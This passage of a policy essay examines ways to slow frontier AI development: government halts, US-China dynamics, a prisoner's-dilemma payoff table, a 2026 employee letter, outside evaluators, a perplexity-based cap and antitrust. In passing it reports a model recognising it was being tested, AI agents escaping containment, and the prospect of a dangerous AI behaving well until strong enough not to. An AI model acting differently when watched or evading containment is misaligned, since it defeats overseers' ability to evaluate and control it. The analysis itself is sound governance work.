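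An international agency would raise the same worry on a larger scale, because whoever could stop every large training run could also exempt themselves. MIRI's rules on what inspectors may see protect companies' secrets, but states would also want assurance that the agency's strongest members were obeying the cap.

### China and the less careful developer

If a halt applies only to American labs, labs elsewhere may catch up. In June, Neo Research, a safety research group in Asia, judged that DeepSeek's v4 Pro model was three to six months behind the Western frontier. A 90-day halt at every American lab would erase half to all of that lead if DeepSeek kept its pace.

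If the US government halted AI development, China might not keep up its current pace. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down once there was nothing new to copy, and chip controls and better security would slow them further. The objection that China would catch up also assumes that whoever catches up is less careful. Neo Research found little misbehaviour in DeepSeek's model, but the result is less reassuring because the model increasingly showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A national halt would at least not give the lead to a less careful American company, which can happen when a researcher resigns from the most cautious lab.

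Neither the US nor the Chinese government is close to accepting a cap. President Trump dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt America's advantage. In June China extended its trade-secret protections to cover data and algorithms. Each country is protecting its technology from the other, which is compatible with some kinds of containment but not with inspection. But the two governments began a dialogue on AI in September, so their positions could change.

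American politics is moving faster. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

### Where would the political will come from?

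Most of these measures depend on political will that governments don't yet have. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that work to prevent AI accidents could therefore backfire. Small accidents alarm people, so if safety researchers prevent them, the public stays complacent and never demands a ban, and more powerful systems arrive with nothing to stop them. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

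Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred accept that a lasting ban may be necessary but reject this way of getting one (*Automation and Its Discontents*). They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the approach would work. Companies can describe an accident that kills a few people as a fault they have fixed, and one that nearly kills everyone may come too late. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to, so there would be no warning.

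Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead to create pressure for a ban on frontier research. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses would have a shared reason to demand a ban, and mass job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch. The losses have to come quickly, because gradual ones let governments calm people with small concessions and lead workers to blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider the uncomfortable implication that people who want a ban might for now support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects.

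They acknowledge that this is ethically dubious and could go badly wrong. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarians, and tension between countries could rise. Workers would also be slow to trust a movement that had helped put them out of work. They answer the objection that dangerous models will arrive before mass unemployment by saying that investors need to see profitable products first. That answer looks weak, since investors backed Safe Superintelligence before it had a product, and labs can use their best models internally before anyone else does.

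Events in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of the accident argument. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other, according to LawAI. The AI Kill Switch Act followed days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, and lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of it. So warnings can come before a catastrophe and can prompt politicians to act. But Congress had passed no law by the start of December, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, before the attack. The accidents also happened at organisations that were trying to prevent them, which removes most of the reason to do less safety work.

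The evidence on labour is less favourable to Sterri and Skjelbred. Transformer reports that by June, unions had helped to defeat bills restricting data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Construction workers gain from building data centres, even if office workers lose from the AI that runs in them. Unions could still turn against AI if job losses spread, but at present they aren't united in wanting less of it.

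### Compared with resignations

Government controls affect people whom no campaign could persuade to leave. Few campaigners have any contact with staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba, but chip controls affect both companies without their consent. A domestic law also covers labs whose staff aren't worried about AI risk.

Government orders could also cause much longer delays than staff departures. In an earlier example, a lab that lost the people responsible for a tenth of its research slowed by about three days a year. One provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could hold up a model for 45 days, about as long as the total delay from 15 years of that slowdown.

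Unlike a resignation, though, legislation doesn't take effect at once. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September, two months after introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing and called the process "frustratingly slow". Arms control treaties with inspection have taken decades. Governments act quickly only when they already have the legal power, as Commerce did in June.

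Controls are easier to reverse than most of what they are meant to prevent. Orders can expire, and an agency can raise a cap if researchers find a way to make larger models safe. This is useful if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, but it also makes containment fragile. One administration can approve chip sales that the last one refused, and the chips can't be recovered after delivery. A new president can't reverse a researcher's resignation, although the researcher can choose to return.

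### How insiders can help governments act

Officials can't show that a model is an imminent danger if they don't know it exists. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the American government knew about it, according to Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted by Transformer. Mowshowitz thinks that under Anthropic's draft, the government's only source of information inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen. An employee who reports a frightening test result could give the Commerce Department evidence for an order, or give a judge a reason to doubt the lab's account.

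Insiders could also help enforce a treaty. A state can hide 1,000 chips in a warehouse, but it needs people to run them. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. In a country that punishes informers severely, each person's chance might be only 0.1 percent, which would reduce the chance of at least one report to 18 percent. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison, and Israel kept its weapons. Testimony is therefore most useful where somebody is able to act on it and willing to protect the witness.

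It can also help create that will. Hashim lists the summer's accidents and employees' warnings of disaster among the things that made stronger laws possible in 2026. An employee with a confidential route to a regulator could give such a warning without resigning.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a lab employee, report an incident to Commerce in confidence. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would have covered the whole industry and which employees could not have waived. Without them, the researchers best placed to justify a halt would have to risk their jobs to do it.

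## Could AI companies agree to slow down together?

AI companies could also agree to slow down without waiting for a law. Several of their chief executives say they would like to. But a company that slows down alone lets its competitors overtake it, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

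Suppose labs A and B each choose between slowing down and continuing at full speed. The table gives invented scores for how much each lab likes the result, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down, but 4 by continuing and taking the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

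### What would change the result

A penalty can make slowing down the better choice for A, whatever B does. If a regulator takes 2 points from any lab that continues, A gets only 2 points if it continues while B slows down, and −1 if both continue.

Verification helps when labs make the choice repeatedly. Suppose the scores are monthly, both labs promise to slow down for a year, and A secretly continues. A gets 4 points a month until B notices and speeds up again, then 1 a month. If B notices after two months, A ends the year with 18 points, compared with 36 if it had kept its promise. A gains by cheating only if B takes more than eight months to notice. But this assumes that B can still respond. If AI speeds up research so much that A can win the race within two months, noticing after two months would be too late.

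The labs might also come to believe that the risk of a catastrophe, which would harm them both, takes 2 points off every outcome in which either lab continues. If B slows down, A now gets 2 by continuing and 3 by slowing down, so it prefers to slow down. If B continues, A still prefers to continue, because it gets −1 rather than −2. Each lab wants to do what the other does, so they need confidence in each other more than they need penalties.

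Losing staff changes A's incentives much less. If some of A's researchers resign, its scores for continuing might fall from 4 and 1 to 3.8 and 0.8. Continuing would still be better for A whatever B does, and B would have the same reasons to race as before. Departures would change A's decision only if the loss were large and the researchers would have stayed had A slowed down.

### The letter of July 2026

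On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

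The signatories did not ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down yet. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) therefore overstates the request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording won many of the signatures. The organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from demanding one, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out how bad things could get.

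akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI told Gold that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment.

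The signers wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Google employee Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao, the EleutherAI founder who had argued with lc in 2022, now works at OpenAI. He wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down, since nobody would stop alone.

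### Signing compared with resigning

Signers keep their salaries, shares and access to their lab's models, all of which Jacob Coxon gave up. But they were asking for something that could change every lab's incentives, while a resignation removes one person from one lab. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines Lab, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. That knowledge is valuable if each lab would slow down provided it expected the others to.

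Critics called the letter virtue signalling and asked why the labs wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The charge of virtue signalling is largely fair, because the executives promised nothing and an Anthropic engineer risks very little by signing the same statement as the chief executive. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers hid their names. Some of them may have feared consequences, though others may just dislike publicity.

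The second complaint is weaker, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. But an executive who never intends to slow down could say the same. Support for a specific, burdensome rule is a better test of sincerity. Anthropic did not do well on this test, because its draft law would have made it very hard to halt a dangerous model.

Resigning and signing can also help each other. When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’: How talk in AI companies is increasingly turning to doomsday* (2026). Staff at several labs then met to organise, and some urged their executives to pause. Coxon had made the case in public, and the staff who had stayed could press it inside the companies.

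### From pauses to outside evaluators

Both leading labs had already stopped some work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning and its work on the next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Each company was responding to its own failures, without any agreement between them.

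On September 12, Amodei proposed something closer to an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He suggested that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. Amodei wanted labs to take enough time to make their models safe, not to halt training, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

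At the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the whole process, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They did not promise to slow AI development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

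The most concrete progress has been on verification. By October 15, six METR employees had office space and hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly. Before this agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought much more control over what evaluators published.

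The METR staff still aren't allowed to see model architecture, so they would struggle to verify some possible agreements. For example, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, had wanted labs to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and it would be hard to confirm that a lab had kept that promise without seeing how its models work.

### OpenAI's measure

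To limit progress, AI companies need a way to measure it. On November 22, Pachocki proposed a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own scores, which labs usually keep secret.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. OpenAI tests its base model on text left out of its training data, in this case the company's own code, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The score, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, so lower is better. The last column converts the scores to typical probabilities, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

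| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. He did not name a first limit or a date. Two days later, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* pointed out that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing.

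His measure has one clear advantage over a cap on training operations, because a limit on the score takes better pretraining methods into account.

But the score leaves out everything a lab does after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by teaching models to reason after pretraining. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's score, they could have built nearly all of the same reasoning models without breaking the agreement.

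Labs also train on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A lab could exploit this by leaving code out of pretraining and adding it later, which would make its base model look weaker on a coding test. Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and proposes using other measurements alongside the score.

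### Anthropic's delay

In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next large pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security. Before using major new methods in training, it would check whether they made models harder to monitor. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

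He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. He estimated that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Anthropic's delay used up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

A lab that followed the payoff table would never do this. Anthropic may have slowed down because its leaders care about the danger, or because they expect a reputation for caution to attract customers and staff. The delay may also set Anthropic back less than it appears to, since researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and start a better run in January. Still, Anthropic let its rivals gain some time, and told them so, less than two weeks after raising $81 billion.

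*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing, limit how far AI can improve itself without people, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. It also repeats Amodei's view that pausing AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone, including China, took part. His answer would help show what Anthropic wants, which matters because a lab that would rather race than pause jointly with its rivals is not in a prisoner's dilemma over pausing, so verifying that its rivals had paused would not lead it to pause too.

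### Competition law

The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, forbids many agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could be seen as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protection for joint research covers it only partly. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

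AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would strangle new companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because small companies can less easily afford compliance. But a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and let everyone else catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent.

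The legal problem may also be smaller than the companies suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that they already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. An agreement about how to test models should be easier to defend than one about how fast to improve them. A law that set the pace for every lab would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

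### China, open models and distrust

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and neither government has shown much interest in an agreement that would cover both countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic said in a report that a pause would work only if well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and others could verify that they had. Chinese and American labs could accept that principle and still disagree about who should verify compliance.

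Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create another difficulty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* expresses doubt that their developers would accept a shared cap. Even if they did, and the leading labs stopped at a score of 0.70, open-weight developers would reach 0.70 some months later and could lawfully release their models. The labs would then have to make the world safe for freely available models at the limit, as well as prepare to go beyond it.

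Distrust between the companies' leaders makes a joint slowdown harder. Shaya Zarkesh worried that Anthropic's staff need to think badly of OpenAI to justify racing it. Evaluators reduce the need for trust, but only if they have similar access at every lab and the labs can't choose lenient ones. Risk reports and written safety frameworks are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game, and he says Anthropic has written one safety framework for California's law and another that it really uses.

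### Pledges to walk out

Employees could provide some of the enforcement that an agreement lacks. If enough of them promised to leave any lab that broke it, their departure would penalize the lab for continuing, which ordinary resignations don't do.

No public pledge of this kind has come to light. The closest is a LessWrong proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, in which researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if at least N employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, or keep working but do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each lab without naming the labs. The author suggests first surveying researchers on what they would accept, but cannot launch the project.

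The condition protects researchers from acting alone, but it lets the least willing lab decide whether anyone stops. The author's list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it is 21 percent. Requiring only four labs would raise the chance to 41 percent, but the other three would keep working. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would need people from xAI to join.

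In a pledge to enforce an agreement between companies, staff would promise to resign if, for example, an outside evaluator found that their own lab had passed the agreed limit. To deter cheating, the resignations would have to delay the lab by more time than it gained. With the exponent of 0.4 used earlier, a lab would have to lose 26 percent of its research labour for a year to cancel a six-week gain, and about half to cancel a three-month gain. If AI supplied half of the labour, losing 26 percent of the total through resignations would mean losing about half of the human labour.

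Few pledges would attract that many people, but a smaller one could still help detect violations. If 50 researchers resigned on the same day, rival labs and regulators would know that something was wrong, even if confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from explaining it. In this case, it would also help if they joined a competitor that had kept the agreement, because the lab that broke it would fall behind while the competitor remained bound by the limit.

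Amodei offers some evidence that labs pay attention to why people choose an employer. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Adopting a popular practice is also a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up a lead.

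Pledgers would have to keep their word when doing so would be hardest, just after their lab had moved ahead and while their shares were rising. Publishing their names would make it embarrassing to back out, but would also let managers identify them and dismiss them or keep them away from sensitive work beforehand. Anonymous pledgers would be safer and easier to recruit, but a manager deciding whether to break the agreement would have less reason to believe them.
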